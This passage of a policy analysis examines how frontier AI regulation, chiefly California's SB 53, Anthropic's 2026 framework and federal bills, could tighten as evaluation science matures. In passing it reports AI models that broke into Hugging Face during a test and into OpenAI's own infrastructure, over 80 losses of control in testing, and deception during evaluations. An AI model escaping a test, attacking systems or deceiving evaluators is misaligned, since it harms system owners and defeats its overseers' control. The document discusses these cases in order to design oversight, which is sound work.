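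Frontier AI may also have too few companies for such a market. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition among regulators will be hard to sustain where only two or three firms develop a type of AI, because each regulator needs several customers and must be able to lose some. They imagine a government overseeing five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. With only a handful of frontier developers, the government might supervise about as many regulators as developers, and each regulator would be very reluctant to lose a customer.

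They take two warnings from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight, and the law shielded them from liability for their errors. In the Boeing 737 MAX case, they blame underfunded and inadequate oversight by the US Federal Aviation Administration. A government that lacks the money or expertise to regulate developers directly may not supervise private regulators well either.

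Hadfield and Clark doubt that public employees will invent good regulatory technology. Britain's AISI, a government body, is evidence against this because it built some of the best cyberattack tests available. A state could therefore develop its own tests and still license private companies to use them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on Hadfield and Clark's idea and proposes that competing private bodies set technical standards, run evaluations and audit developers, so that developers meet "an elevated standard of care". Courts might also compare a developer's conduct with such standards in a negligence case.

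### What the premises rule out

China already has technical rules of the kind Anthropic opposed. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard, which serves political control as well as safety, that requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. An inspector can easily check these figures, but Hadfield and Clark write that the effect of such requirements on the quality and cost of AI systems is still unknown. The immaturity of the science is a reason not to write such numbers into a law on catastrophic risk, because the pass marks would be guesses and the questions would soon be outdated.

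The immature-science argument's premises don't rule out liability, management-based rules or audits of adherence, because none of these requires the state to know which safeguards work. They do mean that performance standards could be enforced only against clear failures, since in close cases a court would also be guessing. Audits of adequacy and licensed private regulators need people who can judge a safety case without a reliable standard for passing it. METR and AISI show that such people exist, but there are few of them, so a shortage of experts might delay these duties more than the immature science does.

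Open-ended duties can still become technical rules, as Anthropic warned about SB 1047, and auditors may add their own checklists. A bad checklist could spread through the industry much as a bad statute would, although auditors could drop it faster than a legislature could amend a law.

These premises justify requiring disclosure alone only if courts, auditors and regulators would be worse judges of a release's safety than the developer that profits from it. Anthropic's own view that developers lack adequate incentives is a reason not to leave the final judgement to them, even if they know more than officials do.

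## Ways to tighten requirements as knowledge grows

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments agree on safeguards now and strengthen the rules as capabilities evolve, but it doesn't say who should strengthen them or when. A law can specify both, and California's SB 53 nearly did. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed a draft that let the Attorney General update which companies the law covered. Amendments agreed with the bill's author would also have made developers report when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds, and required yearly outside audits from 2030. Governor Newsom signed the bill eleven weeks later without any of these three provisions, and with a yearly report to the legislature in place of the Attorney General's power.

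These and similar devices differ mainly in what sets them off and who then decides.

| Device | Trigger | Who decides | Result | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | A date each year | Lawmakers, on an agency's advice | A proposal to change the law | Lawmakers can ignore it |
| Delegated updating | New evidence or a yearly deadline | An agency | New thresholds or reporting duties | The agency can also loosen them |
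| Binding standards | A recognised body adopts a standard | That body | Developers must meet the standard | The body may be slow or lack expertise |
| Capability trigger | A model crosses a threshold | Whoever tests the model | Heavier duties for that model | A developer that tests its own model gains by not finding the crossing |
| Default date | The calendar | Lawmakers, in advance | A stricter duty starts unless they stop it | The date is a guess |
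| "State of the art" duty | Practice improves | A regulator or court | Developers must keep up | People disagree about what the state of the art is |

### Reviews and delegated powers

SB 53's review covers only the definitions that determine who the law applies to. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department doesn't have to consider what a framework should contain or which incidents developers must report, so it could meet this requirement without mentioning the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The review could even reduce the law's coverage, because the department must follow a federal definition as far as that is consistent with the law's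 purposes, and Congress might choose a narrower one.

Only lawmakers can act on the advice, which matters more where laws are slow to change. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out that California passes hundreds of bills a year and could probably update SB 53 when necessary, whereas changing a federal law can take years even when people broadly agree. A review clause like California's would therefore be much weaker in a federal law.

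Under the July draft, the Attorney General would have redefined "large developer" by regulation from 2027, after considering whether companies could tell early and easily that the law covered them and whether outsiders could check. He could not have added smaller companies or ones well behind the frontier, but would have had to send the legislature a proposal if he thought they posed a substantial catastrophic risk. FPF's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a privacy think tank, confirms that the final bill replaced this power with recommendations. Under the vetoed *SB 1047*, a state agency would also have revised the definition of a covered model every year, subject to a board's approval. Newsom wrote in his veto message that "adaptability is critical", but the law he signed a year later was harder to adapt in this respect.

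ARI also wants a federal agency to be able to change what frameworks must contain and which incidents companies must report. With that power, a California agency could have added break-ins at other companies to the list of reportable incidents without waiting for the next legislative session. The EU's AI Act already has some of this flexibility over which models it covers. By default, it treats a model trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, but the regulator may also consider capability tests or the number of users, and a scientific panel can alert the regulator to dangerous models that the threshold misses.

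It seems better to let an agency replace one requirement with another than to let it only add them, provided it publishes its reasons and the statute keeps a minimum that the agency can't change. Banning removals would stop the agency from loosening the rules, but it would eventually produce the long list of pointless duties that Amodei warned about.

### Standards that become binding

SB 53 doesn't require developers to adopt any technical standard. SB 813, one of the two audit laws of September 2026, goes a little further. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the July version, a new commission would write a minimum standard and an advanced one for AI auditors to use, and review both at least once a year. The commission could also test the standards in voluntary pilots. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself make anyone liable.

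A later law could make such standards compulsory, and Newsom's expert panel has recommended something close to that. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the panel proposes that the state set baseline requirements, which licensed verifiers would turn into test procedures. This division of labour resembles the regulatory markets that Gillian Hadfield, a member of the panel, has proposed.

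A statute that adopts a standard has to say which edition it means. Naming the 2027 edition lets the requirement become outdated like any other statute, while adopting whatever edition is current in effect lets the body that writes the standard write law. A reasonable compromise is for each new edition to take effect after a few months unless the legislature or a responsible agency objects. The body's membership also matters. SB 813's commission, as drafted in July, reserved one of its seven seats for an academic who has researched AI safety. The other seats went to two businesses, civil society, workers, the state accountancy board and the Attorney General. Such a group could oversee auditors sensibly but would need a lot of outside help to judge a simulated cyberattack.

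Australia announced a plan on 10 November 2026 that would make frontier developers respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes, with a new regulator to enforce the duty. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the government has not published draft legislation. The plan's effect will depend largely on whether "respond to" means "comply with".

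Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The requirement gets stricter as methods improve, without anyone amending the text. But if the leading companies all drop an expensive safeguard at about the same time, a regulator will find it harder to argue that the state of the art still includes it.

### Capability triggers and default dates

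The amended July draft would have given a developer 15 days to tell the Attorney General that a model had reached one of the developer's own thresholds for the first time. This requirement would have needed no agreement on the science. But the developer would also have chosen the threshold, run the test and interpreted the result, and Anthropic's scaling policy showed how burdensome consequences discourage a company from declaring a crossing. A law can reduce this problem by counting a threshold as crossed when the developer can't rule it out, or by having someone else run the test.

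A legislature can also use two thresholds. The California Assembly committee quoted Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reported that the model had passed an "early warning" threshold for cyberattacks. Google thought revisions in the next few months might reach the critical level. At that level, a model cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. A legislature could require a company to prepare its safeguards at the warning and switch them on at the critical level, so that declaring a warning would burden the company relatively little.

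*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would take the choice of thresholds away from developers. Federal agencies would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, each with required safeguards, and publish them within six months. The levels would be modeled on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and biosafety levels for laboratories. The analogy is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a virus, can become more dangerous when its owner buys more computing power. Six months is also very little time, given Anthropic's trouble defining its own thresholds, so the first levels would have to be provisional.

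Legislators can set a default date for a requirement to start without having to decide whether the science is ready. The July draft delayed audits until 2030 to let a market for AI auditors develop, and a version of SB 1047 would have started them in 2028, according to the California State Assembly. Auditors have more reason to train staff if they know when audits will become mandatory. If the legislature instead waits until there are enough auditors, there may never be enough, because few firms will prepare to do audits that the law doesn't require.

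The start date can easily be wrong. A date of 2030 seemed cautious in July 2025, but by September 2026 Newsom was ordering agencies to speed up the audit laws, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). A future duty is also easy to cut from a bill because nobody relies on it yet. SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, was left predicting that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

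### What could count as a mature science

All of these devices except default dates require someone to judge when the evidence justifies a stricter duty. Anthropic's 2024 letters give no criteria for that judgment. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep definitions in line with "scientific literature" but doesn't specify which findings should lead to a change. Other proposals partly address this, but they don't provide a full set of criteria with figures and a named judge.

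One piece is agreement between independent evaluators. The July draft of SB 53 would have made developers describe how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments, which the enacted law doesn't require. Agreement is easy to overstate when most models pass. Suppose that two laboratories each flag 10% of models as dangerous, entirely at random. They will still agree about 82% of the time:

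0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If two laboratories reported 85% agreement when chance alone would produce 82%, the result would mean almost nothing. A common correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that gives (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A legislature should ask for the corrected figure, and for tests on models close to the threshold, where the verdict is in doubt. Even then, two laboratories can agree because they share the same faulty test.

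So the test should also predict something outside the laboratory. Researchers would have to test the hazard levels in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* against real incidents. Catastrophes are too rare for this, but there are enough near misses. With details of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control in testing, and of similar cases at other companies, researchers could check whether the models that score worst on control tests also escape most often. A test that ranks models correctly would be useful even if nobody could convert its scores into a probability of disaster.

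Incident reporting is important because without it, the data that could show that a test works will stay inside the companies. In an executive order, Newsom asked for a definition of reportable incidents that includes attacks like the one on Hugging Face. His panel then recommended wider reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

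Safeguards need a different kind of evidence, namely that they hold up when outsiders attack them. Under the executive order, an independent organisation would continually verify the effectiveness of an emergency shutoff. Filters could face the same requirement, but even if a red team fails 60 times in a row, the true success rate of attacks could still be about 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks, but real attackers learn from each other and keep trying, so the result should expire after some months.

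A legislature needs hardly any of this evidence to make companies report incidents, but all of it to ban models that exceed a numerical score. Some duties also produce evidence that a legislature needs before it imposes others. Anthropic made this point in March 2024, before its first letter on SB 1047, in a passage the California State Assembly quotes. It said it wasn't obvious which standards AI systems should meet, and that "the way to learn that is to prototype such a regime".

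### A path for cyber risk

If a legislature wants to move from disclosure to a required safeguard in four steps, cyberattack is the best danger to try this on, because its tests are the most repeatable.

The legislature could start by making results comparable. It could add the number of attempts, the token budget, whether safeguards were on, and how testers dealt with cheating to the summaries that SB 53 already requires. This change needs very little evidence to justify it, because publishing these details can't block a release. Google's 2025 warning would have been enough evidence.

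The next step is a common test that every developer has to use, such as a simulated company network, still with no pass mark. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements in September 2026. Before requiring a common test, the standards body should have at least two laboratories run the same models through it and get similar results. If the results didn't match, developers would go on publishing their own tests while the body worked on a better common one. AISI's ten attempts per model would be too few for a legal comparison. It takes about 40 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 30% and a 60% success rate at the 5% significance level. The body would also have to keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly.

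The state could next require independent testing, once outsiders had shown that they could run the common test on a full, unreleased model in time for a launch without leaking anything. It wouldn't need to prove that developers had been dishonest, although a few spot checks in which outsiders got higher scores than the developer would make a strong case for the requirement. But Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Newsom's panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors. That approach seems right for a test whose result could later trigger a burdensome duty.

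The final step, a required safeguard, needs much more evidence. Investigators would have to find that models with high scores give attackers more help, including against networks with active defenders, which current simulations lack. The safeguard would have to hold up when outsiders try to defeat it. The legislature would also need some idea of how much it would hinder defenders, because companies can use the same models to find and fix their own security holes. A filter that refuses both attackers and defenders could leave more systems open to attack. The rule might then require any model that completes the simulated network in more than half its attempts to have safeguards that outsiders defeat less than 1% of the time, with an exception for verified defenders, and let the developer choose how to meet that standard (the figures are invented).

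The law could immediately require companies to contain a model while testing its hacking ability, because this is mostly ordinary security. OpenAI reports that the models behind the Hugging Face attack also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

### A weak first step or a bad test

A legislature could also set a deadline for each step. Whether the next step should then begin automatically depends on which would do more damage, tightening the requirements too early or too late.

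Slow lawmaking can prolong both a weak disclosure law and a bad test that took effect automatically, so it doesn't settle whether requirements should tighten automatically. If lawmakers have a 20% chance of revising an AI law in any given year, either mistake has a 41% chance of surviving four years unchanged (0.8⁴). People tend to mention only one of these risks, depending on whether they fear lock-in or delay.

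But how much harm each mistake does depends on the duty. An unnecessary round of independent testing takes some money and perhaps a few weeks. A bad pass mark can keep a harmless model off the market or give a dangerous one official approval, and developers will train their models to pass it. On the cyber path, independent testing could therefore start on a fixed date even if the standards body had missed its deadline, while a safeguard tied to a score should take effect only after a deliberate decision. The test itself should lapse after a year unless the body renews it, but the duty to undergo testing should remain. Evaluators could then drop a test as faulty as SWE-Bench Pro and use their own judgement until the body found a replacement.

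The panel's proposed emergency power would help with dangers that tests missed. Officials could halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The developer could challenge the order in court, and the state would have to withdraw it once the danger had passed. UA.News reports that the Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order and update its safety guidance. A state with this power has less reason to set a pass mark early, while the right level is still in doubt. But the power only helps if officials learn of the danger in time, and they can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

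California's experience gives some support to the view that lawmakers can tighten requirements without automatic mechanisms. The panel recommended mandatory standards less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect, before the first scheduled review was due. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). But these steps came only after a series of attacks by AI agents, and the legislature hasn't yet voted on any of the proposals. If the first serious incident had been a catastrophe, tightening the law in response would have been too late to prevent it.

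## Why Anthropic called for binding rules in June 2026

A month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Amodei wrote in an essay that it was time to go beyond transparency to "more serious and binding regulation of AI". Anthropic published the Advanced AI Framework alongside the essay, a set of proposals mainly for the US federal government. Developers would still choose their own tests and safeguards, but outsiders would judge the results and government could act on their findings.

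### Duties in the framework

The duties would fall on companies that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as the companies this would cover.

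Each company would have to test its models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. This list adds cyberattacks to the risks in the 2025 proposal and drops chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Every six months, the company would have to publish a risk report stating how much of each risk remained after its safeguards. The report would also have to cover any models used only inside the company that were substantially riskier than its public ones. Anthropic wants a member of the public to be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the danger as someone with all the developer's information.

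Each developer would also have to start engaging an independent evaluator regularly within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the company's most capable models and question its staff. It would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's estimate of any of the four risks. In the running example, an evaluator could write that the leaky filter left too much biological risk, even if the developer had kept every promise in its own framework. The review would therefore assess whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, whereas Illinois requires only a check on whether developers do what they said they would.

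| | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion |
| Public risk assessment | With each new model | With each significant new model and every six months |
| Outside evaluators | Developer describes any use it makes of them | Developer must engage at least one |
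| Whistleblower protection | Certain employees | Employees and contractors |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Scaled to global revenue and rising with repeat violations |
| Power to stop a model | None | Several options |

The proposal improves less on SB 53's incident reporting rules. It would make the theft of model weights reportable even if it hurt no one, but it still excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The Hugging Face attack would therefore have raised much the same doubt under Anthropic's proposal as it did under California's law.

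About half of the document covers public defences, such as early warning of disease outbreaks, stockpiles of respirators and faster repair of software flaws. A government can build most of these without testing AI models, so immature science was never a reason to delay them.

### Who could stop a model

Anthropic recommended penalties for lying about compliance and for failing to test, publish or report. It offered several options for blocking dangerous models because it thought there was "much room for debate" about how to do it.

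One option is an agency that could act if a developer didn't produce the required reports, or if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. The agency could also act if the company's or evaluator's assessment found that a deployed model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

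Legislators could restrict this power by making the agency go to court, perhaps with temporary orders for imminent dangers. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. The evaluator's judgement would then usually be decisive, since few companies will declare their own product a significant danger. An official who thought an evaluator had been too lenient could challenge its independence, qualifications or access, but not its conclusion. Much would then depend on who chose the evaluator. Anthropic suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, but did not make this a requirement.

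Amodei compared his plan to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs before airlines may use them. But the framework doesn't require a developer to wait for an evaluator's review before releasing a model, so a company could release one between reviews and face consequences only later. It also leaves others to decide whether "significant risk" means one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

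Anthropic added that a legislature could start with a "lighter-touch model" of enforcement and revisit the choice as AI advances and evaluators improve. It didn't say how good evaluators would have to become, or who would decide when they were good enough. Critics found the same gap in the case for waiting in 2024, although under this proposal developers would have binding duties in the meantime.

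### More evidence of danger than progress in testing

Amodei justified the change by saying that "the risks are clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. In a summary published alongside Amodei's essay, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. These flaws are better evidence of danger than a test score because they were in software that people use.

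But Amodei claimed this much only for cyberattacks. He believed that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind", but Anthropic had been making similar forecasts since 2024. In January he had wanted stronger evidence of concrete, imminent danger before going much beyond disclosure. By that standard, the case for binding rules was strong for only one of the four risks, yet the framework applies the same duties to all four.

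Anthropic still called the discipline of evaluating and governing AI "young" and acknowledged that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". Cyber tests had become more repeatable, but in the same month METR got three very different time horizons for one OpenAI model. Mythos Preview mostly provided new evidence about what form the danger takes. It gave regulators much less evidence about which safeguards work, and none about how to keep tests from becoming outdated.

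The politics had changed as well. Amodei described a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI that had left policymakers unusually open to new ideas. He wrote that disclosure had previously felt like all that was possible, so the political change probably explains part of Anthropic's shift toward binding rules.

### Did disclosure first, regulation later work as planned?

Amodei presented the June proposals as the next stage of a plan. Disclosure would give the public and scientists a better view of the risks, and legislators could then use the evidence to "precisely target the most concerning risks". Anthropic backed disclosure laws in 2025, a model showed dangerous abilities in 2026, and the company then called for binding rules. That sequence fits his account, and it is not what one would expect if Anthropic had only been stalling.

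The disclosure laws contributed little evidence, though. SB 53 had been in force for just over five months, and California's first annual report on incidents was not due until January 2027. The evidence on Mythos Preview came from Anthropic, which was publishing system cards before any state required them, and from AISI, a British body that has no role under SB 53. The proposals are also not precisely targeted, since a legislature could have required developers, before anyone had heard of Mythos Preview, to hire an evaluator and disclose the remaining risk.

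Alternatively, immature science may never have been a sufficient reason to stop at disclosure. SB 1047 had already proposed combining outside audits with lawsuits that could be brought before any harm occurred. Anthropic now warned that "the cost of waiting for perfect policy is having none during a critical period", which is close to what its critics had been saying since 2024. Amodei also worried that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. If he was right, those steps would have suited the middle of 2025 at the latest, when Anthropic was proposing a disclosure law. In October 2024, the company had given governments eighteen months to act, which ended in April 2026.

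Anthropic can fairly reply that the models of 2024 gave attackers relatively little help, and that a clumsy rule can be too burdensome to justify while the danger is distant but worth having once it is close. But this reply depends on the danger having been distant in 2024, and Amodei wrote in August of that year that serious misuse might be only a year away.

On balance, the second account fits the texts better. Immature science explains why both the 2025 and 2026 proposals leave tests and safeguards to developers. It doesn't explain why Anthropic left outside evaluation out of the core duties in 2025 but treated it as urgent in 2026, when it still considered the supply of evaluators immature. The evidence of danger and the political opening better explain that change.

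### Too weak for some critics and too strong for others

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173* of his weekly newsletter, thought the proposed policies would help on the margin but were far from sufficient. His most serious objection was that they "entirely ignore internal development and deployment of frontier models". That is overstated, because the risk reports would cover the riskiest internal models and the security duties would apply to the whole development environment. But under the proposal, a developer could still train a model and use it internally without consulting an evaluator. A month later, the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, made his objection look stronger.

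Zvi also wanted a catch-all category for dangers that nobody has listed yet, applying Anthropic's own earlier worry about fixed lists to its list of four. Under the framework, an agency could review each year which companies the law covers and might get wider powers to update the guidance, but he expected such reviews would usually change nothing.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, accused Amodei of "softpedaling". He counted one throwaway line about loss of control in an essay with long passages on AI's benefits and the leadership of democracies. The framework includes loss of control among its four risks, but its half on public defences offers only "promising directions" for dealing with an escaped model, such as ways to detect and shut it down.

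Critics on the other side alleged regulatory capture, meaning that a company seeks rules its rivals will struggle to meet. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted this charge on the day the essay appeared, and described the ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. The Washington Examiner ran an opinion piece, *Anthropic Armageddon*, whose headline said that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, made the charge at greater length in August. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and an advantage for China, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

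Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller competitors. The framework's thresholds support this claim, since a start-up would have no obligations until it earned or spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and Anthropic would be among the first companies to pay for compliance. The prediction of queues is also mistaken, because the proposal never makes a model wait for approval.

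The charge is stronger for models whose weights anyone can download. Their developer can't restrict access after release, and an evaluator would have to allow for users removing the safeguards. A company that publishes weights could therefore find it much harder than Anthropic to get a favourable review. Amodei said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models", but the framework's duties for developers include no separate provision for them.

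Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, defended regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. This is a good answer to the claim that regulation always destroys competition, but it is less reassuring about AI, an industry only a handful of companies can afford to enter.

The Next Web noted that the essay appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, fighting the Pentagon in court, and watching Congress negotiate over blocking state AI laws. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai suggested that the essay also advertised the company's early compliance to investors. These motives may be real, but they don't show whether the proposal is sound. Critics had also said that Anthropic's preference for light rules in 2024 served its interests, and an accusation made against both positions can't be strong evidence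 against either.

### A binding order without a law

Days after the essay appeared, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, including Fable 5. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the grounds as "undefined national security concerns". It was the first time the US government had made an AI company restrict access to a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Evans (2026) reported that by 28 June officials had eased the order to let about 100 named American companies and agencies use the models, and that OpenAI's latest models had faced the same restrictions.

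Officials told Wired, which Zvi cites, that Anthropic would have to make sure nobody could get around Fable's safeguards before releasing the model again. Security experts replied that this was impossible. The episode strongly illustrates the immature-science argument, because officials who didn't know what safeguards could achieve demanded a result that no developer can deliver.

The immature-science argument compares a prescriptive statute with a disclosure law and assumes that developers keep control of their safeguards under a disclosure law. In June 2026 the federal government had no statute on frontier safety and intervened anyway, without a published test or finding. Evans, a technology analyst, laughed at the safety advocates who had asked for restrictions for years and objected when some arrived. But the order would have been much harder to issue if the government could act only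 on a published evaluation and only through a judge. Zvi doubted that such limits would hold, because the framework allows temporary orders for imminent dangers, and officials had treated Fable as an imminent danger when he saw none. Under Anthropic's version, those orders would at least lapse unless a court upheld them.

The administration's formal policy was much milder. Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up voluntary testing, in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. When the details followed in August, Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* criticised them for not clearly defining the main terms and for exempting models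 with downloadable weights. Voluntary tests under a secret framework may teach officials something, but the public learns less from them than from the system cards that California requires. The White House accord of September 2026 was also voluntary, so a developer can ignore it without breaking any law.

### Binding duties in Congress

Meanwhile, members of Congress had begun to write binding requirements into bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One would require developers of advanced AI to publish safety information, report incidents and undergo outside audits. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that envision a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI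 safety framework* (2026).

The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, goes further than Anthropic's framework on timing. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check the model for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. This resembles the queue that Sacks predicted, except that a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill prescribes no particular safeguard in advance, but the agency could prescribe one for each model, so it would need the knowledge that Anthropic said officials lacked in 2024.

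Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might well not have covered it, and SB 53 has much the same gap.

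Anthropic also turned its framework into a draft federal bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger to it within 72 hours. Of the options for blocking a model that it had listed in June, the company chose one of the most restrained. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to show a federal judge in Washington a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control.

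Those limits would have forced the department to take its complaint about Fable to a judge. They would also make it hard to stop a model early, because a court would need evidence linking a test result to real casualties. For biological weapons and loss of control, that link is the weakest part of the science. Automated research is one of the framework's four risks, but it is not among the grounds for blocking a model. Anthropic no longer treats the immaturity of the science as a reason to spare developers binding duties, but under its proposals that immaturity would still often protect them from the strongest remedy.

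The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had opposed any such override unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Whether the draft meets that condition depends on how one counts the framework's optional powers, because a legislature could pick the weakest of them and still follow the framework.

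The same question divides Congress. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on frontier AI oversight, would stop states from adding new duties in those three areas. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would instead keep state laws with stronger protections, though she had not yet released a revised text. If Congress passed the original version, California probably could not enact its expert panel's recommendations on outside verification or faster incident reports.

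Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for requiring developers to adopt risk frameworks. It also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Trump can still veto bills. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think states may move faster than Congress, with Democrats about to take full control of six more state governments.
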